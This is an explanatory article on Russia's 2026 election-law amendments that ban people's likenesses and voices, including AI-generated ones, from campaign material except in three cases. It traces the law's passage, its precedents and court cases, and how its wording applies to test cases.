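# Russia's 2026 ban on AI-generated likenesses and voices in election campaigning

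## Russian campaign rules before 2026

In April 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, passed amendments to election law that ban people's likenesses and voices from campaign materials, except in three cases. Vladimir Putin signed them in May, and they first applied to a national vote at the State Duma election of 18 to 20 September. Many news reports describe the change as an AI ban because it covers likenesses made with artificial intelligence, but it also covers ordinary photographs, dead people and people who never existed. Russia has restricted pictures of people in campaign materials since 2016, and the old rule was stricter in one respect.

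### The State Duma and the September election

The Duma has 450 deputies, who serve five-year terms. Voters elect half of them from party lists and half from 225 single-member districts. An ordinary bill needs 226 votes to pass. The ruling party, United Russia, had 311 sitting deputies before the election, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Update on Preparations for the State Duma Vote* (2026), so it could pass such a bill on its own.

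A bill goes through three votes in the Duma, called readings. At the first reading, deputies debate the bill's general idea and decide whether to take it further. A committee then sorts the proposed amendments, and the deputies vote on them at the second reading to settle the text. A bill can change a great deal at this stage. The third reading is a vote on the whole text, with no new substantive amendments. Lawyers and language editors normally check for contradictions and slips between the second and third readings. If they have done this in advance, the committee can ask the Duma to hold the third reading on the same day as the second, and this happens often. It saves a sitting but leaves outsiders almost no time to read the amended text before the Duma adopts it. The bill then goes to the upper house, the Federation Council, and from there to the president for signature.

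All 450 State Duma seats were at stake in September 2026. According to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma elections set for September 20, 2026*, this would be the first parliamentary election since the start of the full-scale war against Ukraine. Voting lasted three days, as it commonly has in Russia since the COVID-19 pandemic, and 39 regions elected their own parliaments at the same time.

Competition was limited well before the campaign opened. By mid-June, Russian Election Monitor had counted 32 members of Yabloko, a liberal party campaigning for peace, whom the authorities had barred from standing. Most were barred for "displaying extremist symbols", on the evidence of an old social media post with a picture of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Such a finding bars a person from standing for a year. Yabloko lost its chairman, Nikolai Rybakov, who had headed the party's list in 2021, because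 of one. The party itself was later removed from the election. The Communist Party (KPRF), which has seats in the Duma and does not oppose the political system, lost two candidates in the Omsk region over a photograph from a 2019 protest against Facebook, whose parent company Russia banned as extremist three years later.

Russian Election Monitor, a hostile observer that puts the word "elections" in quotation marks, gives specific figures on party representation in the election commissions, which run the vote and handle complaints. In Moscow, Yabloko got no seat on any of the city's 127 territorial commissions, for the first time in 33 years. In the Orenburg region, the KPRF got nominees onto five of 28. A party in that position has few people inside the system who could speak up for it in a dispute.

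### Campaign material and how a party files it

Most Russian campaign rules are in the Basic Guarantees Law, Federal Law No. 67-FZ of 2002. Andrei Buzin (2024), in *Взлет и падение российского избирательного законодательства*, a history of Russian election law, ranks it directly below the constitution and above the separate statutes on presidential, Duma and regional elections, which in turn rank above the decisions of election commissions. When the Duma changes the Basic Guarantees Law, changes to the other statutes soon follow. The Central Election Commission (CEC), the federal body in charge of elections, drafted most of the 2002 law. Buzin approves of parts of it, including Article 48, which defined campaigning, but says Russian election law began to decline in the years just after it was adopted.

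The law defines campaigning as activity during an election campaign that urges voters, or aims to urge them, to vote for or against a candidate or list. Campaign material is any printed, audiovisual or other material that contains signs of campaigning and is meant for mass distribution during the campaign. RCOIT's *Модуль 10. Информирование избирателей. Предвыборная агитация*, a lecture from the CEC's training centre for commission staff, lists these signs. They include an open call to vote for someone, a forecast of what will happen if a candidate wins, and a text that is mostly about one party and praises or criticises it. The last item on the list is broad, covering any activity that helps create a positive or negative attitude towards a candidate or party.

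The law treats neutral information about the election separately from campaigning. Yaroslav Ershov (2026), in *Особенности участия граждан Российской Федерации в предвыборной агитации на современном этапе*, traces this distinction to the 2002 law; the statutes of 1994 and 1997 regulated only campaigning. The rule on pictures applies only to campaign material, so it does not cover a news report about a candidate, for example.

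Citizens, parties and other public associations may campaign. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Выборы в Госдуму — 2026* (2026), a guide in the parliament's newspaper, also lists those who may not, including state bodies, army units, charities, religious organisations, foreigners and journalists at work. Foreign agents (people or organisations the Justice Ministry has registered as under foreign influence) may not produce campaign material for others either. Citizens not acting for a candidate may campaign only in ways that cost no money.

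For anything that does cost money there is a fixed procedure. Russia's Supreme Court described it in *Об отдельных вопросах, возникающих у судов при рассмотрении дел об административных правонарушениях* (2024), its guidance to lower courts on campaign offences. Suppose a party wants a leaflet:

- It must have the leaflet made in Russia, by a firm or sole trader that published its prices within 30 days of the official announcement of the election and sent them to the commission. The printer has to offer every party the same terms.
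- It pays in advance from its election fund, the account that holds its campaign money.
- The leaflet carries the names of the printer and the customer, the print run, the date and a note that the fund paid.
- Before handing out a single copy, the party gives the commission a specimen, the addresses of the printer and the customer, and proof of payment. At federal and regional elections it adds a machine-readable file.

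Material for television and newspapers goes through a similar step, but the party must also tell the commission which candidates' pictures it used. Commissions therefore had reason to look at faces long before AI became a concern.

The party must file the leaflet, but the Supreme Court's guidance does not mention any need to wait for approval. Filing still lets officials see the leaflet and object to it, and handing out material that breaks the rules is an administrative offence. The system works less well online. One scholar Ershov discusses wanted candidates to submit their social media posts to the commission before publishing them. Ershov doubts that commissions could check so many posts in time, and it is hard to see how they would.

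### Whose picture a party could show

The restriction on pictures dates from April 2016. The Moscow Times' *Opposition Campaign Leaflets Banned for Putin Cartoon* (2016) reported that September that politicians could no longer use the name or image of anyone who was not a candidate, though the Supreme Court's later account of the rule mentions only images. The rule's scope was unclear from the start. In Krasnoyarsk the commission stopped a Communist candidate from using a hand-drawn picture of Stalin, then gave way after the CEC said that the restriction did not apply to dead people or to "hand-drawn images". Nikolai Lyaskin, an opposition candidate in Moscow, tested this by printing leaflets with cartoons of Putin, two ministers and a businessman close to the president. His district commission told him to withdraw them, even though they were also drawings. A member of an association of political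 lawyers told the newspaper Vedomosti that there were still no clear criteria for cartoons and that candidates should be careful.

By 2024 the official reading was much stricter. The Supreme Court's guidance, which cites paragraph 9.1 of Article 48, treats it as an offence to use images of any individual, "including a deceased one", in campaign material. It lists photographs, video recordings, works of art and images created with computer technology. As exceptions, a party may show the candidates it has nominated at that election, and candidates may show themselves. In either case the candidate may appear in a crowd ("among an indefinite circle of persons", in the statute's phrase).

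Under the old rule, a party could use images only of candidates it had nominated. It could not print a photograph of a well-known actor who supported it, of its own leader if he was not standing, or of an opponent. It also could not use images of anyone under 18, including childhood photographs of its candidates. The rule was still in force in March 2026, shortly before the Duma changed it, when A. V. Ilinyh's article *Предвыборная агитация и искусственный интеллект* described it in the same terms.

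In elections, a party could quote a person who was not a candidate if that person was allowed to campaign and agreed in writing, and if the party filed the agreement with the commission. An actor could therefore endorse a party in print, but the party could not put the actor's photograph beside the quotation. At referendums, written consent was enough for pictures as well. The third exception in the 2026 amendments loosened the election rule for living people. It allows the likeness of another living person who consents, which is close to what already applied at referendums.

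Most reports miss this change. Russian Election Monitor, for example, writes that United Russia "retains" the ability to use Putin's image with his consent. Under the earlier candidates-only rule, the party could use his image only if he stood on its list. In 2026 it gained the ability to use his image when he is not standing, and on paper so did every other party with a popular figure who was not a candidate.

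The Supreme Court had already interpreted the law in 2024 as banning campaign images of dead people, but some reports present the ban as new in 2026. Meduza's *Russian region bars Communist Party from using Lenin in campaign materials* (2026) dates it to May 2026. Russian Election Monitor also describes it as a new loss for the KPRF, which campaigns with Lenin and Stalin, and for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDPR), whose founder Vladimir Zhirinovsky died in 2022. Both may be right about practice, because the CEC had exempted the dead in 2016 and commissions may have continued to allow such images after 2024. The 2026 amendments most likely wrote into the statute an interpretation that the court had already adopted but few officials had enforced.

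The court's mention of computer technology also covered AI-generated images, though it did not name them. Systems that copy faces train on many images to represent a face as a set of numbers, keeping the features that identify a person largely separate from pose, expression and lighting. Given some photographs of a politician, such a system can generate that face with a new expression or put it on another person's body, frame by frame. Similarly, a voice-copying system trained on many speakers reduces a short recording to a numerical profile of the voice, then produces any text in that voice. A deepfake is a realistic product of these methods that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Думу внесен законопроект, по которому дипфейки при совершении преступлений станут отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026) lists the usual forms as a swapped face, an imitated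 voice or a whole scene built from scratch.

Before 2026, Russian law had a provision against deepfakes in campaign material, separate from the rule on pictures. The Supreme Court's list of offences includes misleading images and recordings passed off as genuine, "including those created with computer technology". The provision covers sound, which the rule on pictures did not, but it applies only to deceptive material, so it does not cover an AI-made picture that fools nobody.

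In 2025 the KPRF's branch in the Chelyabinsk region went to court over a leaflet it had ordered, which showed AI-generated people in the style of a Soviet poster. On 22 August the regional commission had ruled the leaflet unlawful because it showed images of people, some of whom looked under 18. The party challenged this in the regional court and won, with the support of the prosecutor's office. According to Ilinyh, the court held that the law protects only real people, and that the party had shown it wanted abstract figures and had used nobody's photograph. The appeal court reversed the decision. It relied on the Constitutional Court's view that campaigning must not manipulate voters or give them a distorted idea of a candidate, and it found that the leaflet did contain images of people, who were attractive and shown in a style dear to many voters.

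As Ilinyh argues, this is a broad reading of the statute. Little in the appeal court's reasoning depends on AI, since the same objection would apply if a hired painter had produced the same attractive workers. Ilinyh suspects that a leaflet made without AI would have drawn little notice and that the courts would have treated it as a plain breach of Article 48. He also doubts that anyone could have punished the KPRF under the provision on deception, because the party had said from the beginning that the picture was AI-made.

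## How the ban came about, up to its signature in May 2026

### The digital Zhirinovsky

Before the ban, the best-known use of AI by a Russian party was the LDPR's digital copy of its founder, Vladimir Zhirinovsky. He led the party for three decades until he died in April 2022, and Leonid Slutsky then took over. In June 2023, the party presented a chatbot at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum that answered questions in Zhirinovsky's voice and manner.

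Systems of this kind usually use a language model, trained or prompted with a person's speeches, to write answers in that person's style, and a voice model to turn the text into speech. The answers are new, so a copy of Zhirinovsky can comment on events since his death. The operator also has a good deal of control over the answers.

The LDPR had an obvious reason to want this. Vedomosti's *«Со Слуцким идут те, кто верят в Жириновского»* reported on 24 June 2026 that the party was starting its first Duma campaign without its founder, Vladimir Zhirinovsky. The headline quotes the view that Slutsky's followers are those who believe in Zhirinovsky.

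While the Duma was considering the ban, www1.ru's *Neuro-Zhirinovsky will not be allowed to campaign in elections* reported that the LDPR would lose both the synthetic voice and the AI-made pictures. On paper, the Supreme Court's 2024 guidance had already ruled out the pictures, so the party's real legal loss was the voice. Only the provision on deceptive recordings had applied to sound, and a party that openly presented the voice as computer-generated could probably have used it in a campaign until May 2026.

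### AI in the regional campaigns of 2025

Ilinyh's March 2026 article describes a rapid rise in AI campaigning in Russia and abroad, mainly between 2022 and 2025. He says it really began in Russian campaigns with the regional and local elections of September 2025. He has no figures to support this, because the CEC had published no statistics on AI in campaign material. The commission was monitoring for fakes and deepfakes but had not reported any results.

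His two Russian examples are both from 2025, and neither is a deepfake. One is the KPRF's Chelyabinsk leaflet, the subject of what he considers the first Russian court case about AI in campaigning. The other is a set of videos from Chuvashia, a republic on the Volga, that showed the governor, Oleg Nikolaev, and his team walking out to music with unnaturally large animals behind them.

Ilinyh cites the Chuvashia videos as an example of material that nobody complains about. If they counted as campaign material, showing colleagues who were not standing was probably a bigger legal problem than showing animals. The old rule let a candidate show himself but made no exception for such colleagues.

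Two examples are little evidence of a trend, though Ilinyh has a plausible explanation for why there are so few. He thinks most AI-made material goes unnoticed because viewers cannot tell it from ordinary material, especially in municipal elections, where a realistic photograph or banner may attract no attention. It is therefore hard to know how common AI was in Russian campaigns before the ban. The case that reached the courts involved a party that had been open about using AI.

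Some uses of AI also had a practical appeal, since a party that generates its own pictures does not need to use a photographer's. Ilinyh quotes D. Yu. Voronin, a member of a territorial election commission, who asked whether campaigns could use AI to create a favourable image of a candidate without infringing anyone's copyright.

### Pamfilova's warning

CEC chair Ella Pamfilova asked for legislation at the youth forum Territory of Meanings in July 2025, about seven weeks before the September vote. According to www1.ru's *AI and Elections* (2025), which cites the news agency Interfax, she said that existing law did not account for the risks of AI and that deepfakes might circulate during the coming campaign.

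Her main concern was confidence in the result. She said AI could undermine an election's legitimacy once it became possible "to simulate possible violations and falsifications". An example would be a fake video of officials stuffing a ballot box. She said she was sure the authorities would cope, but called for systematic legislation going "far beyond the electoral processes". The CEC would study the problems of the September vote and propose protective measures, and parliament could work on new rules in its autumn session.

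The 2026 ban does little about this danger because it applies only to campaign material. A fake video of ballot stuffing need not urge anyone to vote for or against a party, and its maker is unlikely to file it with an election commission. Pamfilova had asked for something much broader, so her speech is better evidence that the authorities wanted some law on AI than that they wanted this one.

She also overstated the gap in the law. The Supreme Court's guidance already dealt with deceptive deepfakes in campaign material, though not with deceptive material outside campaigning, which was what worried her.

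### What the lawyers proposed

Russian lawyers who wrote about the problem before the bill mostly wanted openness about the use of AI. Ivan Navagin (2025), in *Искусственный интеллект на выборах*, a conference paper by a postgraduate at Moscow State University, compared the rules that other countries had adopted or were considering:

- Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes meant to harm or favour a candidate in 2024. It also required labels on AI-made campaign material and restricted chatbots that simulate a conversation with a candidate or another real person.
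- South Korea banned AI-made deepfake videos for the 90 days before a vote, but allowed AI for encouraging turnout and for parties' internal work.
- In the United States, federal and state bills mainly proposed telling voters when a campaign had used AI, through a plain notice or data embedded in the file. Some proposed audits of the AI systems instead.

Navagin saw transparency as the common aim of these measures. He argued that AI in elections should remain optional and secondary, and that people should be able to find out how a system works. Where the state uses AI, he wanted access to the training data. He also thought that people involved in elections should learn to write instructions for AI systems, partly so they could recognise manipulative uses that get around the rules.

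Ilinyh wanted more control and proposed adding articles to all the election statutes. These would require labels on AI-made campaign material, limit what campaigns may generate, and set rules for candidates' use of their own photographs and videos. Campaigns would have to tell the election commission in advance that they were using AI. Those that broke the rules would face administrative penalties and could lose their registration.

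Ilinyh went further still on deepfakes, proposing that AI services be required to identify their users so that the authorities could trace a fake to its maker. Services would be liable if they failed to do so or refused to hand over the data, and Russia could block foreign ones that would not cooperate. He admitted that Russia can restrict access to foreign platforms but cannot cut it off completely. He also considered it pointless to block every AI service, since this would hurt many ordinary users and people would find ways around it.

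When Ilinyh wrote, the Duma already had a more permissive bill before it. It would have amended the law on Duma elections to allow AI-made images of people in campaign material, provided that all AI-made material carried a special mark. Ilinyh says the dispute over the KPRF's leaflet would never have arisen under such a rule.

Ilinyh still thought the bill was poor. It covered only Duma elections, and it was so permissive that a campaign could generate a close likeness of a real person from existing photographs without that person's knowledge. The government had given the bill a negative opinion, and Ilinyh expected it to fail in that form. About a month later, the Duma adopted a different bill with nearly the opposite rule, a general ban with a few exceptions.

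### A bill about party programmes

The Duma probably added the ban to bill No. 1155581-8, which deputies submitted in February 2026. Kutafin Moscow State Law University's *Дайджест федеральных законов и законопроектов* (2026) summarises the bill's purpose as letting parties in regional and local elections choose whether to publish their programmes in a periodical or online. The bill originally had nothing to do with AI or pictures of people.

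It is not certain that this bill became the law that Putin signed. Both are titled "On amending certain legislative acts of the Russian Federation", but Russian bills often have that title. The signed law also changed the rules on publishing party programmes, which is better evidence of a match. The bill was before the Duma's committee on state-building and legislation, and the legislation committee approved the ban, according to Profile's *Комитет Думы одобрил запрет на ИИ-образы людей в предвыборной агитации*.

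Thirteen deputies sponsored the bill, with Dmitry Vyatkin of United Russia listed first. The others included Anton Gorelkin, also of United Russia, and two deputies from the party New People. Four belonged to the LDPR: Andrei Lugovoy, Vladimir Sysoyev, Kaplan Panesh and Dmitry Novikov. If this was the right bill, these four had sponsored the text that the Duma later used to stop their party from using Zhirinovsky's voice in its campaigns. They would not have known this from the bill they submitted in February.

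Every faction except the KPRF supported the bill at its first reading, www1.ru reported. The site does not give the KPRF's reasons or make clear whether its deputies voted against, abstained or did not vote. If the bill was No. 1155581-8, it dealt with party programmes at that stage, and the likeness rule seems to have been added only by the amendments for the second reading. The KPRF's position at the first reading therefore probably had nothing to do with likenesses, including its own use of Lenin and Stalin, or with its right to print AI-made workers on leaflets.

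The KPRF had good reason to object later. It had defended the use of an invented face on a leaflet in Chelyabinsk, and no party could do so again because the ban covers people who never existed. The timing suggests that the Duma had the case in mind, though the appeal court had already ruled the same way.

### From committee to signature

In mid-April, the committee recommended the amendments for the second reading. On 15 April, another Duma committee advised against compulsory labels for AI-made content online, as Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026) reported.

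The Duma passed the bill on 21 April, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026), which gives no vote count. The article calls the vote the "second and final reading", so the Duma presumably held the second and third readings that day, about a week after the committee approved the bill.

Business Magazine says the amendments are meant to limit the misuse of technology, including deepfakes, and to make campaigns more transparent, but it does not attribute these aims to any particular deputy. These aims explain why deepfakes would be restricted, but not why the same rule should cover an ordinary photograph of Lenin, which misleads nobody about who he was or whether he is alive.

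The news reports described a narrower law than the one the Duma had passed. Business Magazine presented the consent requirement as a rule about AI-generated images and voices. www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (2026) described a ban on AI-generated images and voices of real, fictional and dead people without "their written consent", although fictional and dead people cannot give consent.

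The bill then went to the Federation Council, which had to deal with it in the eleven days between the Duma's vote and Putin's signature. www1.ru reports that he signed on 2 May. The legal department of the Irkutsk regional parliament (Законодательное Собрание Иркутской области) confirms the date in *Заключение на проект закона Иркутской области № ИЗ-1666* (2026), its official opinion on a regional bill. The opinion cites the law as Federal Law No. 130-FZ of 2 May 2026.

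Changes this close to a campaign are normal in Russia. In May 2025, for example, the Duma cancelled that year's by-elections for its vacant seats. Seven districts had no deputy and more than three million voters were left unrepresented, according to Ridl's *evolution of electoral control* (2025).

Officials were still warning about AI three weeks after the signature. Alexander Kharichev, who heads the Kremlin department that monitors social processes, expected AI to be an important part of the Duma campaign and saw a growing risk of misleading material, www1.ru reported on 23 May. Vladimir Dzhabarov, who heads the Federation Council's commission on protecting state sovereignty, said hostile actors were recruiting specialists in AI and open-source intelligence (research using public information) to interfere in elections. He worried that provocative material might appear during the voting.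 Such actors are unlikely to submit their leaflets to a Russian election commission for checking.

### The rest of the package

The ban was one part of a wider law on how Russia runs elections. Profile's summary of the committee's decision mentions AI in campaigning together with the automation of elections. A fuller account comes from the Irkutsk regional parliament, whose lawyers reviewed a bill to bring two regional election laws into line with the amended Basic Guarantees Law. Apart from the ban, its main parts were:

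- **Results.** Election commissions may draw up their protocols, the official records of the count, and the tables that combine them in electronic form. They must still issue a paper copy of an electronic protocol.
- **Observers.** The CEC decides how to submit the lists of people who will observe the vote.
- **Money.** Commissions must publish on their websites the financial reports of candidates and parties, along with data on what their election funds receive and spend.
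- **Bank accounts.** Parties will have to wait longer for the right to open special election accounts remotely. It will apply only to elections called after 1 January 2028.
- **Party documents.** A party can prove its status and name with data from the state register of legal entities. The law also clarifies how parties that nominate candidates must publish their programmes.
- **Voter lists.** Heads of local administrations no longer have to supply voters' details directly for compiling the lists.

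The list may be incomplete because it comes from a bill on regional and municipal elections, which did not need to repeat federal provisions that apply only to Duma or presidential elections.

Most of these changes are administrative, and some, such as the publication of campaign finances, are useful to voters. The changes to protocols and observers could affect the conduct of an election more than the ban does. Observers use copies of protocols to check whether a polling station's figures match the published result, so the requirement to issue a paper copy is an important safeguard. The rule on observer lists gives the CEC more say over the procedure parties must follow to get observers into polling stations.

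The regional election commission submitted the Irkutsk bill, which would extend the ban beyond national elections by adding it to the laws on elections to the regional parliament and local councils. The parliament's lawyers found no legal objection and recommended the bill for consideration.

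## What the amended law allows and forbids

The Irkutsk bill is also a close guide to the wording of the ban, because its clauses cite the Basic Guarantees Law paragraph by paragraph. On 17 June 2026 the Irkutsk regional parliament passed the bill at first reading and decided to hold the final reading at the same sitting, without working on amendments. The bill contains two versions of the clauses on likenesses, one for elections to the regional parliament and one for municipal elections. They differ by only a few words, so the drafters probably copied both from the federal text.

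The old federal rule on pictures was paragraph 9.1 of Article 48 of the Basic Guarantees Law. The new version is most likely in the same place, with the general ban directly after it. In the Irkutsk law on parliamentary elections, the exceptions are in part 10.1 of Article 52 and the general ban is in part 10.1-1.

### The three exceptions

In the Irkutsk wording, campaign material may show an individual or reproduce an individual's voice only in these cases:

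1. A party uses a candidate it has nominated, including one on its list.
2. A candidate uses himself or herself.
3. The material uses another person who is a Russian citizen aged 18 or over, who has consented in writing, and to whom none of five listed restrictions applies.

A party may show everyone it has nominated without their consent, while a candidate may show only himself. If a candidate in a single-member district wants to use his own election fund for a leaflet showing him shaking hands with his party's leader, he needs the leader's written consent, even if the leader heads the party's national list. The party could print the same picture from its own fund without asking either of them. The Irkutsk bill also narrows a neighbouring clause to cover only the two exceptions for candidates, and this is most likely the clause that makes consent unnecessary for them.

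The party's exception depends on nomination, so a party can print a candidate's image on leaflets before the commission registers him. It is less clear whether the party can keep handing them out if he later drops out. He is then no longer a candidate, so the party would presumably need his consent.

The consent exception does not specify who may use the other person's likeness, or for what purpose. Parties and candidates can both rely on it, and the other person could be an actor, a local pensioner or another party's candidate. The consent goes to the election commission on a form approved by the CEC. The older rules on who may campaign still apply, so using a journalist's likeness may break those rules even if the journalist has signed the form.

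### Candidates in a crowd

Both exceptions for candidates also cover pictures of the candidate "among an indefinite circle of persons". "Indefinite" most naturally means people who happen to be there and whom the picture does not single out. The phrase predates the 2026 amendments. Without it, a party could not use a photograph of its candidate at a rally or on a busy street because of the strangers in the background.

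Business Magazine misread the phrase, reporting that candidates may use digital versions of themselves in materials for a broad audience with no specific target group. In the Irkutsk text, the phrase clearly describes the people pictured with the candidate, not the audience.

The phrase fits a wide shot of a factory floor, but hardly fits a posed portrait of the candidate with one worker named in the caption. Many campaign pictures fall between the two, such as one of a candidate listening to an elderly woman in a courtyard. The text sets no maximum number of people and no test of whether a viewer could recognise them, so a careful party would get the woman's signature.

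The law is harder to apply to video because the crowd phrase covers only images. If a passer-by asks the candidate a question on camera, the phrase may cover her face but not her voice. Under a strict reading, the party would have to get her consent or cut the sound. Commissions seem unlikely to insist on this for general crowd noise, but the text does not exempt it.

The candidate must also appear in the picture, so a party may not illustrate its popularity with a rally photograph that shows only supporters.

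### People who may not appear even with their consent

The consent exception does not cover anyone to whom certain paragraphs of the Basic Guarantees Law apply. The Duma wrote these paragraphs for other purposes, mostly to set rules on who may stand for election.

- **Article 3(6)** bars foreigners, stateless people, foreign and international organisations and foreign agents from activity that helps or hinders an election. The equivalent article of the *Federal Law on Elections of Deputies to the State Duma*, in its 2014 wording, mentioned only non-profit organisations among foreign agents. The 2022 law *О контроле за деятельностью лиц, находящихся под иностранным влиянием* applies the term to individuals too. Vladimir Nakapkin (2024), in *Ограничение участия иностранных агентов в избирательных правоотношениях*, a conference paper, notes that this law also keeps foreign agents off election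 commissions. The consent exception already requires Russian citizenship, so Article 3(6) matters mainly for Russian citizens on the foreign agents register.
- **Article 4(3)** denies the right to vote and to stand to people whom a court has declared legally incapable and to those serving a prison sentence.
- **Article 4(3.1)** stops Russian citizens from standing if they also hold a foreign citizenship, or a residence permit or similar document that lets them live permanently abroad.
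- **Article 4(3.2)** deals with convictions. A person sentenced to prison for a grave crime may not stand until ten years after the conviction is spent, or fifteen years for an especially grave crime. There are shorter bars for extremist crimes and some lesser ones. The bar for displaying extremist symbols, which kept many Yabloko members out of the 2026 election, is here too. Presnyakov (2025), in *Restrictions on Passive Suffrage Due to Convictions*, examines whether the constitution permits such limits on "passive suffrage", the right to stand.
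- **Article 4(3.6)** stops people from standing if they were involved in an organisation that a court has banned or closed down as extremist or terrorist. As adopted in 2021, the bar lasts five years for founders and leaders and three for others.

The extremism bar is the least predictable. JURIST's *Russia moves to ban members of ‘extremist’ groups from Parliament* (2021) reported that when the bill passed its first reading in May 2021, the Kremlin's critics saw it as a way to keep prominent opponents from standing. A later amendment on presidential elections, similarly worded, covered heads and members of such organisations as well as "others involved in them", according to Interfax's *Ban on running for Russian president planned to be extended*. Andrei Makartsev's study of refusals to register candidates, *К вопросу об отказе в регистрации кандидатов* (2023), found that officials often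 relied on social media posts as evidence of involvement. The same kind of evidence could now bar a singer from endorsing a party.

Only one of the five provisions, Article 4(3), takes away the right to vote. An actor with a second passport or a Spanish residence permit, for example, can vote in Russia but cannot appear in a party's advertisement. www1.ru summarised the requirement as consent from a citizen "without restrictions on electoral rights", which is roughly accurate if those rights include standing for office.

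The restrictions most affect parties whose politicians the authorities have already barred from standing. While a finding like the one against Yabloko's chairman, Nikolai Rybakov, is in force, a party cannot show its chairman even as a consenting supporter. The new freedom to show people who are not standing therefore does not cover politicians barred on these grounds.

Foreign agents cannot appear in campaign material at all. The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Ban ‘Foreign Agents’ From Running for Political Office* (2024) reports that the Duma voted unanimously in May 2024 to stop them from standing for any office, so the exceptions for candidates no longer apply to them. Article 3(6) rules out the consent exception. The ban also covers hostile uses, so United Russia may not print a photograph of an exiled politician on the foreign agent register to attack him, even if he consents in writing.

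People who are only affiliated with a foreign agent may appear, but the material must state the affiliation. According to Interfax's *Putin signs legislation regulating individual foreign agents running in elections* (2021), for candidates this category includes anyone who has founded, managed or worked for a media outlet designated as a foreign agent. The affiliation label is the only one that the new clauses on likenesses require, so a party does not have to tell voters that a picture or voice is AI-made.

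### The general ban

Apart from the three exceptions, the Irkutsk text bans the likeness or voice of any human being, "including fictional or deceased", in campaign material. The ban covers pictures and audio recordings made with "information technologies".

The general ban matters for dead and fictional people. It changes nothing for living people, because the list of exceptions already begins with "only". The exceptions refer to a "natural person", the legal term for an individual as opposed to a company. The general ban uses the ordinary word for a human being and explicitly includes fictional ones, which rules out the defence the KPRF used in the Chelyabinsk case.

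The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in these clauses. They refer to "information technologies", a much broader term that would cover a photo editor, a drawing tablet and arguably a digital camera. The term follows the word "including", so it is only an example. Without it, the clause would still cover AI-made pictures of a person because it covers pictures of a person however they are made.

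Press accounts that described the law as an AI ban covered only part of the rule. Business Magazine's account of the consent requirement, for example, implies that a party could print an ordinary photograph of an actor without asking him, which the text of the law forbids.

The clause also contains no test of realism, intent or harm, so it bans crude AI-generated drawings as well as convincing deepfakes. Captioning an image as AI-generated does not make it lawful.

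Unlike other Russian rules on fakes, the election ban covers even a genuine, unretouched photograph, because it doesn't require the use of AI or made-up content. The provision on misleading campaign material in the Supreme Court's guidance requires deception. A criminal-law bill that Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in July 2026 would increase the punishment for crimes committed using AI-made recordings or pictures, but only if these imitate things a person never said or did, or show a person the technology invented.

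In campaign material, the ban covers only likenesses and voices. A party may print Lenin's name, tell the story of his life or criticise a rival by name, as long as it follows the other campaign rules.

This limit is less certain because the Irkutsk text adds *образ* in brackets after the Russian word for a picture. *Образ* can mean an image, but it can also mean a character or persona, such as the role an actor plays. If it means only a visual image here, the LDPR is allowed to campaign with a chatbot that answers questions in writing in Zhirinovsky's manner, with no face or voice, but not if it means a persona.

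It is also unclear how literally officials should read the word "human". The clause makes no exception for symbols, monuments, paintings or pictures with a person in the background. Read literally, it would keep the Russian coat of arms off leaflets because it contains a rider killing a dragon, though presumably nobody in the Duma intended this. The election commission in the Tyumen region, which objected in August to a photograph of a Lenin monument, reads the clause strictly. According to Argumenty Nedeli's *Коммунистам запретили гордиться мертвым вождем* (2026), the commission considers it unlawful to include the dead in campaign material "in any form".

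### Eight test cases

The examples below assume that the item is campaign material and that its maker has followed the other rules on printing, payment and filing.

| Material | Result under the text | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's own AI avatar | Lawful | Exception for candidates |
| A faked recording of a rival | Unlawful | No consent from the rival |
| A genuine photograph of a rival | Unlawful without the rival's consent | The same rule applies to real photographs |
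| A dead party founder | Unlawful | The general ban names the dead |
| An AI-generated crowd | Unlawful on its own, unclear around a candidate | The general ban names fictional people |
| A cartoon character | Unlawful if human, otherwise probably lawful | The general ban covers only human beings |
| A consenting celebrity's cloned voice | Lawful if the celebrity is eligible | Consent exception |
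| A child with its parents' consent | Unlawful | Minimum age of 18 |

A candidate may campaign through an AI avatar of themselves, and a party may make an avatar of any candidate it has nominated. The general ban covers computer-made likenesses "except" in the three permitted cases, so the exceptions must cover them too. The clauses don't limit what the avatar may say. A party could make its own candidate's voice say something the candidate never said, although the provision on deceptive recordings might then apply.

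It is unclear how much an avatar can differ from the candidate and still count as the candidate. A version with fewer wrinkles presumably still counts. One that shows the candidate as a schoolboy probably breaks the rule on minors, since the Supreme Court has treated candidates' childhood photographs as images of people under 18.

The law clearly forbids a party from campaigning with a faked recording of a rival, because the rival is another person and has not consented. This is the case that most resembles press accounts of the law. The ban applies even if the recording fools no one, so an obvious parody in a cloned voice is just as unlawful.

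Deciding whether the recording is campaign material can be harder. A forged phone call in which a candidate admits to taking a bribe would probably qualify if someone circulated it during the campaign. It contains no appeal to vote, but the definition of campaigning includes activity that helps create a negative attitude towards a candidate. A human impressionist is a more difficult case. He uses his own voice and may have signed a consent form, but a commission could decide that he is reproducing the rival's voice.

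The law treats genuine photographs and recordings of a rival the same way as fakes, so it covers much more than AI. A party may not print a real picture of an opponent, or play a real recording of him promising not to raise taxes, unless he agrees in writing. It may print an account of the promise, because the ban on likenesses and voices does not cover written words.

Ekaterina Khodyreva (2025), in *Право на изображение гражданина*, describes the right to one's image as a personal right that Russian law recognised fairly recently. Civil law normally requires consent to use someone's picture but makes an exception for public interests. The election clauses contain no such exception, even for a photograph of a serving minister at work.

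A photograph from a debate might show the party's candidate and the rival together. The wording about crowds is unlikely to cover such a photograph, because a named opponent at the next lectern is hardly part of an "indefinite circle". The party would be safer cropping the rival out.

The text forbids using a dead party founder's image or voice in campaigning, whether in an archive photograph, a recording of an old speech or an AI-made copy. A dead person cannot be a candidate or sign a consent document. The family cannot sign for him because the exception requires the consent of "such a person", meaning the one who appears.

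This also differs from civil law, under which close relatives can allow the use of a dead person's image. *The Use of Digital Images of Deceased Actors in Films* (2026), a legal article on digital copies of actors, discusses how much discretion heirs should have. A film company could negotiate with Zhirinovsky's family over a digital double, but nobody can give the LDPR permission to use one in campaign material.

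The clauses do not directly cover what happens when a person consents and then dies. If a supporter signs a consent document in July and dies in August, with the leaflets already in print, his consent has probably lapsed, because the exception requires a person who "is" a Russian citizen, in the present tense.

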